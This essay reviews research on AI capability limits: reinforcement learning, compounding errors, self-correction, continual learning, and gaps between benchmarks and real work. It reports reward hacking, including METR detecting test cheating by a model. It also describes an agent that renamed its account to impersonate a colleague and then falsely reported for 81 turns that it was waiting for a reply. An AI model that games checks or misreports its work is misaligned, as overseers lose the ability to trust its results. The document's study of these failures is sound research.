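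Ord suspects that reinforcement learning brings narrower gains than pretraining. Pretraining covers everything from particle physics to fashion advice, so a model that improves on one subject tends to improve on many. Reinforcement learning may produce great skill in the tasks that developers choose and little elsewhere. DeepMind's early game-playing agents were similarly narrow, and training on one Atari game usually made it harder for them to learn another. Evidence from language models is mixed. Cheng and colleagues trained two models on the same mathematics problems, and on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. But skill at chaining string operations did carry over to Countdown.

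### Richer feedback

Developers can get more than one bit of information from an attempt by giving partial credit, which helps most on long tasks. In the 20-step example, a model with a 50% chance of getting each step right would need about a million attempts for one complete success. If a checker also rewarded each correct step, the model would get useful feedback on its first try.

*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) applies this idea. In its analysis, ordinary reinforcement learning needs exponentially more attempts as tasks get longer. The proposed method gives partial rewards for progress along a single reference solution, which someone must first supply. The experiments were small, and the method remains untested on long tasks for agents. Ord doubts that a finer score would help much in general, because a model might extract only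 a few useful bits from it.

A written critique could give a model more information than a score does. Identifying the first wrong step in a 1,000-step solution takes about 10 bits, and explaining the mistake takes many more. The model could use the critique to revise its work, then train on the corrected version. But the critique has to be right, and for open-ended work a reliable critic may be as hard to build as a reliable score. In mathematics and programming, a proof checker or an error message can already show where something went wrong.

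Reference solutions can also help a model learn from problems on which all its attempts fail. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) found that raising the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 64 improved results, but that models did even better if they first trained with guidance from reference solutions. A full solution gives the model information about every step, which is the advantage Ord attributes to pretraining.

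### What each view implies for a ceiling

If reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities reliable, the trained model's success rate can't exceed the rate the base model reaches over many tries. In Yue and colleagues' experiment that limit would be about 69%, well above the 28% the trained model reached on a single try. Once developers had closed that gap, further progress would have to come from better pretraining or a stronger teacher.

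If models can combine skills through trial and error, the limit on what they can do rises as they learn. They start to occasionally solve problems they once always failed, and training can then begin on those problems. The controlled experiments make this the more plausible view for tasks that a computer can check and that break down into steps the model already partly knows. Progress would then depend on a supply of harder problems and the computing power to attempt them. In these experiments, though, the models already had the basic skills they combined.

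Ord's argument implies that the computation needed to get feedback limits how fast capability can grow. If a task takes ten times as many tokens and still earns a single right-or-wrong score, the model gets a tenth as much feedback per token. Capability could keep growing on short tasks with detailed feedback while its growth slowed on long projects whose outcome is known only at the end.

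## Can AI systems repair errors while working and remember the lessons?

A long project may produce no score until the end, so an agent has to find and fix many of its mistakes along the way. It does this within its *context*, the text and images the model can take into account at one time, including its instructions, its earlier actions and their results. The model's weights stay the same during this work, so a lesson remains available after the task only if it is saved in a note or added through a change to the weights.

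### How errors compound

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the task. It will complete a 100-step task 37% of the time (0.99^100). If it catches and repairs nine mistakes in ten, only one step in 1,000 leaves an unrepaired mistake, and its success rate rises to 90%.

| Share of mistakes repaired | Success on 100 steps | Success on 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
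| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| Half | 61% | 0.7% |
| Nine in ten | 90% | 37% |
| 99 in 100 | 99% | 90% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, reverse this calculation. If p is the success rate per step, the longest task that an agent completes half the time has ln(0.5) / ln(p) steps. That is 69 steps when p is 99% and 693 when it is 99.9%. A gain that would hardly show up in a test of single steps therefore lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate, and the rapid growth of the time horizon could come from ever smaller gains per step.

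The formula assumes that every step is equally risky and that one mistake doesn't lead to another. Researchers have tested both assumptions.

### Does the failure rate change during a task?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same arithmetic to METR's results, using minutes of human working time instead of steps. If an agent has a constant chance of failing per minute, its success rate has a half-life, so an agent that completes one-day tasks half the time would complete two-day tasks a quarter of the time. This model fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve, which suggested to Ord that agents were "not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes". People's success rates fell more slowly as tasks got longer. They completed about half of 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of 12-hour tasks, where a constant failure rate predicts 6%.

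In February 2026, Ord withdrew the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a more flexible curve had shown the rate falling during a task for every model. On a task eight times as long as an agent's 50% horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time, a constant rate predicts 0.4% success. With Ord's typical values, the newer curve predicts about 9% for agents and 22% for people with the same horizon.

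The failure rate would fall during a task if agents got better at avoiding or repairing mistakes as they worked, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance for a hard one. With equal numbers of both, it completes 50% of the one-hour tasks and 41% of the two-hour tasks (the average of 81% and 1%). A constant failure rate would predict 25% for the two-hour tasks, so the rate seems to fall even though it never changes within any task.

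*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves like METR's are usually compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises during a task. Repeated attempts at the same tasks are more informative because they show how much of the variation comes from the tasks themselves. In METR's repeated attempts, Zhao found no evidence of a falling rate and, for several of the strongest models, some evidence of a rising one.

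This result holds only if the first steps of a long task are as easy as they would be on their own. Zhao tested this assumption with chains of simple arithmetic. A small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the task had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when it had 48. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. When Zhao gave the model the second half as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate returned to the level of a short task. Splitting a long task into parts can therefore help, if something checks each part's result before the next part uses it.

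Models from 2026 can do much longer tasks than models from 2025, so they must leave fewer fatal errors per step. But the data do not show whether their failure rate rises or falls during a task.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether a model's own errors make it less accurate. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then had them keep a running total as the words arrived one at a time. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first word. But when the models had to answer without reasoning first, the best one in this test had made a mistake in more than half its runs by the 15th word.

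The researchers then rewrote the earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. Models made more new errors when more of their earlier answers were wrong. Pretraining may explain this, because a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. Larger models performed better in long conversations, but errors in their earlier answers still made them less accurate.

Reasoning models didn't have this problem. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer kept a stable accuracy even when all their earlier answers were wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning taught these models to aim for the right answer rather than the most likely continuation. Another possible cause is that the software removed their earlier reasoning from the context. Since the leading agents of 2026 use reasoning models, this weakness probably matters much less now.

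Errors still come in clusters. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and biology, and found that a step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step had been wrong. An agent working from a false assumption or a file it has damaged will keep making errors even if it doesn't imitate its earlier ones. Hard tasks also produce more errors throughout, so the first mistake need not have caused all the later ones.

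### Self-correction without outside feedback

Early language models were bad at checking their own work. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to solve school mathematics problems, review its answers and try again. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. When the researchers used the answer key to stop it from revising correct answers, its accuracy rose to 97.5%, so it could fix some errors but couldn't tell which answers needed fixing.

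When a model is usually right, revising its answers can lower its accuracy much more than it can raise it. At 95.5% accuracy, fixing half of the wrong answers adds 2.25 percentage points, while spoiling one right answer in 40 subtracts 2.4. Debates between copies of a model didn't solve the problem either. GPT-3.5 scored 83.0% after a debate with nine responses, but a majority vote among nine separate answers scored 88.2%.

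Training has since made models much better at this, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's self-checking showed. Models may already have had a weaker form of the ability. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), Silver, Sun and colleagues inserted errors into models' reasoning and found that a range of models corrected them, including some with no special training in long reasoning.

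*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reviews evidence that models can repair an error when given its location but still have trouble finding it. They can also miss errors in their own text that they would correct in text from elsewhere, which *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) calls the "self-correction blind spot". Adding the word "Wait" can be enough to trigger a correction, so models sometimes leave errors that they are able to correct. One explanation is that training data contain few examples of people correcting their own mistakes.

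*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) points out that a model may score higher after such training by learning to keep the answers it is confident about and change the rest, without learning to find its mistakes. This helps when its confidence is accurate, but it leaves confident errors in place.

### How well do agents recover?

Agents have an advantage over a model that only rereads its answer, because their tools give them feedback. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents that used models from 2025 and early 2026 in *When to Intervene?*. The agents repaired 725 of them (52%) without help, often within a few steps. They repaired 55% of errors on desktop tasks, where the three models tested ranged from 46% to 66%, and 33% on web tasks, which used a different model.

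An agent can repair an error and still fail the task. In Rahman and colleagues' runs, agents that made a mistake completed the task only 30.5% of the time, and 38.5% of the time they never noticed the mistake. Recovery depended heavily on feedback. Software agents often overlooked their errors but recovered because the environment exposed what they had missed. Agents operating a computer more often noticed that something was wrong, but got too little information to fix it.

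Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied errors that agents had failed to fix in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*. They took failed runs on computer tasks, restored the computer to its state at or after the decisive mistake, and had the same model continue. GPT 5.5 recovered in 21.7% of these cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 23.7%. Telling the agents where the mistake was helped up to about three times as much as telling them only that there was one. The agents could see only the last 20 screenshots, and no model recovered without help once the screenshot showing the mistake had clearly dropped out of view.

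These low rates come from a sample that excludes every mistake the agents fixed in successful runs. GPT 5.5 completed 85% of the tasks from a fresh start, and the study included only 27 of its failures. The results show that the errors behind those failures are hard to repair, but they don't show that GPT 5.5 rarely repairs errors.

Agents often have evidence of a mistake but ignore it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used Claude to analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. The paper also describes an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner a question in an office chat. The agent renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns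 reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

Training on repairs can help. When Hu and colleagues trained a mid-sized model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on more successful runs, its success rate from a fresh start rose from 9.2% to 13.8%, but it still recovered in only 0.35% of the restored cases, because flawless examples hadn't taught it what to do after a mistake. Training on examples of mistakes and their repairs raised its recovery rate by 10 percentage points and its success rate from a fresh start to 24.5%.

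The software around the model can also help. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saved checkpoints of the agent's context and working environment so that the agent could return to an earlier point and try again with information from the failed attempt. This improved success rates across several models. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model to choose the best of several finished runs, which raised success on a set of command-line tasks from 81.8% to 90.2%.

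Going back to a checkpoint can't undo a payment or unsend a message. Wang and colleagues estimated that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 runs. In 56, the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or rule again. AgentRewind's information from earlier attempts could help in some of these runs, but only if the agent correctly identifies what went wrong.

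### Why weights stay fixed, and what happens when they change

An agent loses what it learns during a task when the software clears its context. Developers could use the experience to update the model's weights, but they normally freeze them at release. One set of weights serves many users, so an update based on one company's documents might reveal them to another, and a malicious user could teach the model something false. Every update would also change a system that the developer had already tested. Everyday use also rarely provides a clear measure of success, since a user who stops replying may be satisfied or may have given up.

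Another problem is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on new material destroys older abilities. It can happen even in a model with two weights, one for the price of a coffee and one for the price of a bun. Suppose the model first learns that a coffee and a bun together cost 6 euros, and settles on 3 euros each. It then trains on the fact that a coffee costs 4 euros. This changes only the coffee weight, so the model now puts the total at 7 euros instead of 6.

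The model could have fit both facts by pricing a coffee at 4 euros and a bun at 2. But the second round of training didn't include the total, so nothing in it showed that the bun's price should change. In a neural network, each weight is shared among far more facts and skills, and an update for one can damage many others without producing any error in the new training data.

The simplest remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones. In the café case, this would lead the model to the right price for the bun. Developers can also limit how much training changes the weights that matter for older tasks, or freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional ones. But old examples take storage and computing time, and strict limits on change make it harder to learn anything new.

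Such methods already work in narrower systems. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested them on five years of Bosch factory data covering 25 product configurations. The models had to learn each new configuration without getting worse at earlier ones, even though keeping all the old data was impractical. Continual learning methods predicted better and reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives, which included ordinary further training and a separate model for each configuration.

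### Three ways to keep a lesson

For agents based on language models, there are three main ways to make experience last:

| Method | Where the lesson is kept | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and memory files | Text that the agent reads later | Works at once, and people can correct it | The agent has to write down the right lesson and find it again |
| Periodic retraining | The weights of the next version | Helps all users, and developers can test it first | Slow, and misses most details of a particular workplace |
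| Weight updates in use | The weights of the running model | Can build skills that are hard to put into words | Risks forgetting, leaks and lasting errors |

Notes are the easiest to add because they don't change the model's weights. AgentRewind's gains show that information from a failed attempt can improve the next one, at least within the same task. Duan and colleagues also found signs that repairing one error helps an agent recover from later errors of the same type. But Wang and colleagues warn that a false assumption can also survive in an agent's memory and spread when another agent reuses it.

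Hu and colleagues' experiment provides measured evidence that retraining can make lessons from errors last, since the improvement is stored in the model's weights and carries over to new tasks. Their training examples were cleaner than ordinary usage records because they built tasks with known solutions and kept only repairs they had verified. A company that wants to learn from real use first has to identify which of its agents' many actions were mistakes.

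A model in use is easiest to update when it quickly becomes clear whether its predictions were right. For example, NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes a robot's *world model*, which predicts the results of actions and adapts when an object turns out to be lighter than expected. A factory machine breaking down is also a clear signal, but an office agent that writes a poor strategy memo may never get clear feedback on it.

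### Is continual learning the main obstacle?

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) calls the lack of continual learning a "huge bottleneck". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can. On the Dwarkesh Podcast website (2025), Patel described spending more than 100 hours building language-model tools for the podcast and struggling to get humanlike work out of them. A new human editor may also start badly but learns the host's preferences and remembers which cuts went wrong, while the model starts every session from the same point.

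According to an interview summary, TBPN Digest's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2025), Patel doubts that longer contexts can solve this. In the standard design, a model compares each token with all the others, so the computation for this step grows with the square of the context's length. Going from 2 million tokens to 1 billion would take 250,000 times as much computation for this step.

In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Mowshowitz replies that today's models could transform the economy even if they never learned on the job, because people would reorganise work around what the models can do. *Do we need models to be continuous learners?* presents Patel's view alongside that of the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who suggests that AI may not have to learn like a person, just as a Boeing 747 doesn't have to fly like a bird. Long contexts could hold the details of a particular job, while frequent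 retraining supplied general skills.

Whether a long context is enough depends on what goes into it. If a worker's useful notes came to 10,000 tokens a day, a context of 2 million tokens would hold 200 working days of notes. But an agent's full record of one long task can reach a million tokens, so two such tasks would fill that context. The agent would have to select the important lessons and notice when one no longer applied. Cost is a weaker objection than it was, because newer designs replace part of the standard comparison between tokens with methods that need less computation. One model with such a design, Qwen3-Next, outperformed larger standard models in Sinha and colleagues' tests.

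Developers now release new versions of their models every few months, so retraining can spread general lessons within that time. But retraining a model that all customers share would not teach it why one company's invoices need two signatures. That would still require notes or a separate update for that company.

Developers pay for practice environments in which models learn to use browsers and spreadsheets. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel also argues that this is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, AGI is not imminent. The first claim doesn't follow. Employers prefer trained accountants even though people can learn accounting at work, and a developer has to train a model in a skill only once to give it to every copy.

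The growth of the time horizon since June 2025 shows that AI can improve quickly on self-contained tasks without humanlike learning on the job. That doesn't settle the dispute, because METR's human experts are also new to each project. People get faster as they become familiar with a project, but an agent that keeps nothing from earlier work doesn't gain that familiarity. Patel's argument is therefore more convincing for whole jobs than for separate tasks.

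Some developers appear to share Patel's concern. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) reports that a transcript attributed to DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, describes continual learning as central to the company's research. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine.

Copies of a model that learned on the job could work as accountants, programmers and researchers at the same time and pool what they learned, which no person can do. Patel thinks this would amount to superintelligence but doesn't expect it to happen suddenly. In December 2025, writing for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel predicted that AI companies would probably release a first version of continual learning in 2026, but that reaching the human level could take another 5 to 10 years. Patel compares this to learning from examples in a prompt, which GPT-3 could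 do imperfectly in 2020 and which developers have been improving ever since.

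## Where do AI systems still fall short of people, and why?

AI systems can now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, but they still misread images that people find easy and make poor choices about what to research. A common explanation is that they improve fastest where a machine can score their errors, and lag where scoring is slow, expensive or impossible. This explanation fits much of the evidence, but some of the clearest weaknesses probably have other causes.

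### Judgment in research

When METR extended its time-horizon tests in November 2026, it also gave models tasks that a program cannot grade. Newsroom America, drawing on a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

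Newer models were still much better at designing evaluations than older ones. METR rates Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". The bar must be lower than usefulness to METR, since none of the designs were useful. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Experts have to read every design, and a rating like "borderline" can't be converted into a growth rate.

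Scoring arguments raises a different problem, because human opinion may be the only answer key. In September, METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 on a collection of rated arguments called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation. If human ratings are the standard, a model that judged arguments better than the raters would lose points wherever it disagreed with them. Such a test could show that a model had caught up with people, but not that it had surpassed them.

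AI systems also show poor judgment within longer projects. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. On a more open-ended research task, however, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. An agent that picks the wrong measure can carry out every later step well and still produce nothing of value. METR (2026) found that a successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, was substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but still thought it unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

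### Delegated work at OpenAI

Another measure is how often agents succeed at the work that staff give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, reports this for the company's own researchers, counting a task as a success only if the agent completes it without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

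These figures allow a rough estimate of the time horizon inside OpenAI. METR's S-curve has two unknowns, the horizon and the steepness, and two success rates are enough to find both. With 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths in the two bands, the calculation gives:

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
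| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling every five months, which is not far behind METR's trend. But the 80% horizon hardly grew. In March, doubling the length of a task halved the odds of success, while in October it cut them by only 37%. Because length now matters less, agents cope better with long tasks but gain less when tasks are short. If this pattern holds for tasks under two hours, which these figures don't cover, agents fail many short tasks for reasons that have little to do with length.

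The kind of task matters at least as much. Between 1 August and 18 October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for *inference and serving*, the software that runs finished models and delivers their answers to users.

In interviews described in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's researchers also criticised their agents' judgment and complained of "AI slop". They said the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed had come from people, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their edge in ideas. According to the September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people still set the priorities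 and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

### Naam's critique of the benchmark trends

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks such figures undermine the most influential charts of AI progress. Naam estimates a model's time horizon from its ECI score, using the past relationship between the two measures, and then divides that estimate by the horizon on real work inside the company. All horizons are for 80% success. Naam also makes the comparison with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI automates its own development within a few years.

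| Source of the expected horizon | Times OpenAI's internal horizon | Times Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trend, for the same models | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| METR's trend, for the best models on 1 September | 133 | 177 |

The last row assumes a horizon of 26.7 hours, so the internal horizons must be about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. OpenAI's success rates imply a similar horizon for the company, 16 minutes. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied, and concluded that the gap is widening.

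The gap looks larger at 80% success than it would at 50%. On METR's tasks, GPT-5's 50% horizon was about five and a half times its 80% horizon, while OpenAI's October figures imply a ratio of about eight. If GPT-5 is typical, the 33-fold gap would still be a little over 20-fold at 50% success.

One of the three objections Naam responds to is that the ECI may be the wrong measure for this purpose. When the ECI was rising by 14 points a year and the time horizon was doubling every 4.3 months, each doubling corresponded to about 5 points. An ECI error of 3 points, about the size of the uncertainty for Claude Fable 5, would change the estimated horizon by a factor of 1.5. The error would have to be about 25 points, or nearly two years of progress at that rate, to explain a 33-fold gap. The objection is stronger if the relationship between the two measures has changed, because Naam's estimates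 extend that relationship to horizons that METR could not measure reliably with its January tasks.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has published less detail about its agents' success on internal work. But a lead by Anthropic couldn't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because these compare OpenAI's and Google's models with what benchmarks predict for the same models. The ECI is also evidence against a large lead, since OpenAI's best public model roughly ties with Anthropic's on it.

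The objection about impossible tasks is the most serious. Researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could deliver, such as a fix for a fault in someone else's system. If 15% of delegated tasks are impossible, an agent must succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On an S-curve with a steepness of 0.6, as in the earlier example of METR's method, this cuts the 80% horizon by four-fifths but the 50% horizon by only a third. If 20% of tasks are impossible, no agent can have an 80% horizon.

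So a moderate share of impossible tasks could explain much of the gap at 80% success and the lack of growth there. It could not explain a gap of more than 20-fold at 50% success. Naam's claim that benchmarks overstate what agents can do in real work therefore holds up, but ratios above 100 are a poor measure of how much they overstate it.

### Inconsistent answers to easy questions

Agents that fail many short tasks might also get easy questions wrong. On 24 November 2026, Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark of 544 questions that are easy for people. They built it from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and tested 18 models. The five best answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. These five averaged 86% when a question counted only if the model answered it correctly every time, across repeated tries and close variants.

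This measure is the reverse of pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any try succeeds. If a model always failed on the same 3% of questions, it would score 97% however often the researchers asked. If it had a 3% chance of getting any question wrong on each try, five tries would bring the score down to 86% (0.97^5). The drop therefore shows that many errors fall on questions the models usually get right. Kelly and colleagues conclude that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance without revealing its worst.

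Because the questions came from known failures, the exam overstates how often models get easy questions wrong in general. People make careless mistakes too, and a fair comparison would require asking them the same questions repeatedly. But an agent can take hundreds of easy steps in a long task, so even rare mistakes matter if it doesn't notice and fix them.

### How well does missing feedback explain the shortfalls?

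Developers can't train a model to choose research directions by running millions of projects. A laboratory that starts ten major research projects a year gets ten results, each of which takes months to arrive and is affected by staffing, computing power and luck. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by comparison, learned from 5.3 million scored attempts. Developers therefore have to rely on human opinions, another model's ratings, or skills that carry over from other tasks.

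Ease of checking would explain why models are strong at proofs and programming and weaker at designing evaluations. It also fits the acceleration since 2024, which has been mainly in programming and mathematics. But Epoch AI notes that AI companies deliberately targeted these fields, so the trend doesn't show how much of the progress came from ease of checking and how much from developers' effort.

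WeirdML V2 is machine-scored, but progress on it showed no clear acceleration, which helps to distinguish between the possible explanations. If progress didn't clearly accelerate because developers had not trained for the benchmark's conditions, then a quick score doesn't help until someone uses it for training.

Some of the shortfalls fit the explanation badly. Models fall short on *Humanity's First Exam* even though every question has a clear answer. OpenAI's agents did worst at writing inference code, although a programmer can run the code and measure its speed. The tests may miss errors that appear only when many users send requests at once, but no published evidence shows that this is why the agents did badly. Models have also improved in a year at designing evaluations, although no program can score the designs, so at least some of their ability at open-ended work must come from pretraining,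 human ratings or practice on other tasks.

It is hard to measure how much a model's skill at one kind of task carries over to another. Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation, points out that testing this requires knowing what the model was trained on, which outsiders don't know. A model that does well on a new kind of task may have generalised from mathematics, or its developer may have bought thousands of practice examples of exactly that task.

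Developers can use computing power to make a model more skilled when they have an accurate score that is easy to obtain. Without one, they have to use slower methods. Missing feedback can therefore explain why progress is slower on some tasks, but it doesn't show that models can't improve at them.

Slow feedback is also less of an obstacle when old results are available. A forecast about next year takes a year to score, but developers can train a model on past events it has not read about. AI is nearly as accurate as professional forecasters, even though a new forecast may take months to score. Records of research decisions are less useful for training, because a laboratory seldom finds out what would have happened if it had chosen a different project.

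### When errors are expensive

In the *Asterisk* conversation, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that the consequences of errors explain much of where agents do and don't work well. For example, he says tools that research a question and write a report have been more useful than agents that shop online.

Suppose an agent succeeds at 95% of its tasks and each success saves its user time worth 10 euros. If fixing a bad report costs 20 euros, the agent is worth 8.50 euros per report (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20). If a bad purchase costs 300 euros, the agent loses its user 5.50 euros per purchase (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 300), even though it is just as accurate. So if people don't use agents for some kind of work, that doesn't show that agents are worse at it than people.

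AI systems also can't practice as freely when their mistakes would waste money or hurt people. An agent can attempt a programming problem thousands of times for the price of the computing, but nobody would let it make thousands of real purchases or treat thousands of real patients to learn from its failures. Simulations can replace some of this practice if they reproduce the mistakes that matter.

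### Learning from a faulty score

A wrong score can be worse than none, because training then strengthens the wrong behaviour. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well without doing what the score was meant to measure. The model needn't intend to deceive, because training strengthens any behaviour that scores well.

Suppose a model solves a task properly in 5% of its attempts and passes the check through a loophole in another 15%, and both earn the same reward. If training makes both more common in the same proportion until every attempt passes, a quarter of attempts will be proper solutions and three quarters will use the loophole. The success rate measured during training will have risen steadily from 20% to 100%, but the true rate will have risen only from 5% to 25%.

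More training can't fix this, because the faulty score shows no error. Developers have to close the loophole, add another check or have people inspect the attempts. Each of these depends on someone noticing the problem, which is hardest when people find the work difficult to judge. Human ratings have loopholes too. If raters prefer confident answers and have no time to check them, training will favour confidence over accuracy.

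The behaviour can also appear when researchers test a finished model. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In June, it detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same setup. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. METR adds that prompt wording can affect how often a model cheats.

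Because of reward hacking, AI may not excel at every task that a program can score. The quality of the check matters as well as its speed. A proof checker leaves few loopholes once people have confirmed that the formal statement is the intended one. Software tests leave more, because a program can pass them all and still fail on a case nobody thought to include. Almost any automatic score for a business plan would reward something other than a good plan.

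### Missing context

Real work often depends on knowledge that nobody has written into the task. A researcher who asks a colleague to speed up a program may expect the colleague to know which results must stay identical, which machines it has to run on and what the team tried last year. An agent gets only its instructions and the files it can read. Benchmarks avoid this difficulty because their tasks, as the newsletter Understanding AI notes, are mostly well defined, self-contained and easy to verify.

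Context also affects the human side of Naam's comparison. METR times specialists who are new to a project, while OpenAI's estimates of human effort presumably refer to people who know the company's code. A job that takes an insider three hours might take a newcomer ten. METR would then count it as a ten-hour task, and the gap between the two horizons would shrink by a factor of more than three. This could be one of the largest causes of the gap, and it has little to do with whether a program can score the result.

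A company could test this explanation by giving the same agent the same tasks twice, once with the usual instructions and once with an experienced colleague's notes. If the agent's success rate rose sharply with the notes, it had lacked information rather than skill. Missing context can't explain every failure, though, because Mythos 5 sometimes misread detailed instructions that it did have.

### Weak visual perception

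Some of the clearest failures come from poor vision. In *Humanity's First Exam*, 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception errors, and extra reasoning helped far less with these than with errors on text. A model that misreads a diagram can reason at length and still be working from the wrong facts.

METR reported in a January 2026 note that time horizons in mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because of poor perception. That gap is similar to or larger than the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps that Naam found for the same models, even though a program can check the outcome of many of these computer tasks, such as whether the right file is in the right folder. In the same note, METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

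Weak perception explains little of why AI systems fall short on OpenAI's research tasks, which are mainly text and code, or in philosophical arguments. It also looks easier to fix than poor judgment, since developers can generate images with known contents and score the model's answers automatically. If AI systems fall short because they lack feedback, vision should improve quickly once developers concentrate on it. If it stays weak despite such training, something else must be holding it back.

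### Which tasks do people delegate?

Success rates on delegated work also depend on what people choose to delegate. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they gave to agents between March and October, and OpenAI also used an updated method for the comparison. If researchers learned which tasks to keep for themselves, the success rate could rise without any improvement in the agents.

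The bias can also hide progress. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of routine tasks and 20% of hard ones, and researchers delegate equal numbers of both, for an overall rate of 40%. Better agents then succeed at 70% and 30%. If researchers respond by delegating three hard tasks for every routine one, the overall rate is still 40%, and the company's chart would show a flat line despite a gain of ten points on both kinds of task.

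Benchmark tasks are selected in the opposite way. METR explains in its note that developers mostly write tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two. Scores on such tasks tend to rise quickly because the developers left out most tasks that were likely to stay out of reach. METR also could not explain why the price of a job did not predict whether a model would succeed on SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of freelance software jobs. Better-paid jobs should generally take longer, so the length of a task may be a much weaker guide to its difficulty for AI on real jobs than on METR's tasks.

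A fairer comparison would take a random sample of a company's work, set aside whatever its staff would have delegated, and give every task, with the same context, to both an agent and a person who knows the project. The person's failures would show how many tasks were impossible.

### Is the gap growing?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on 10 November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor welcomed METR's more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

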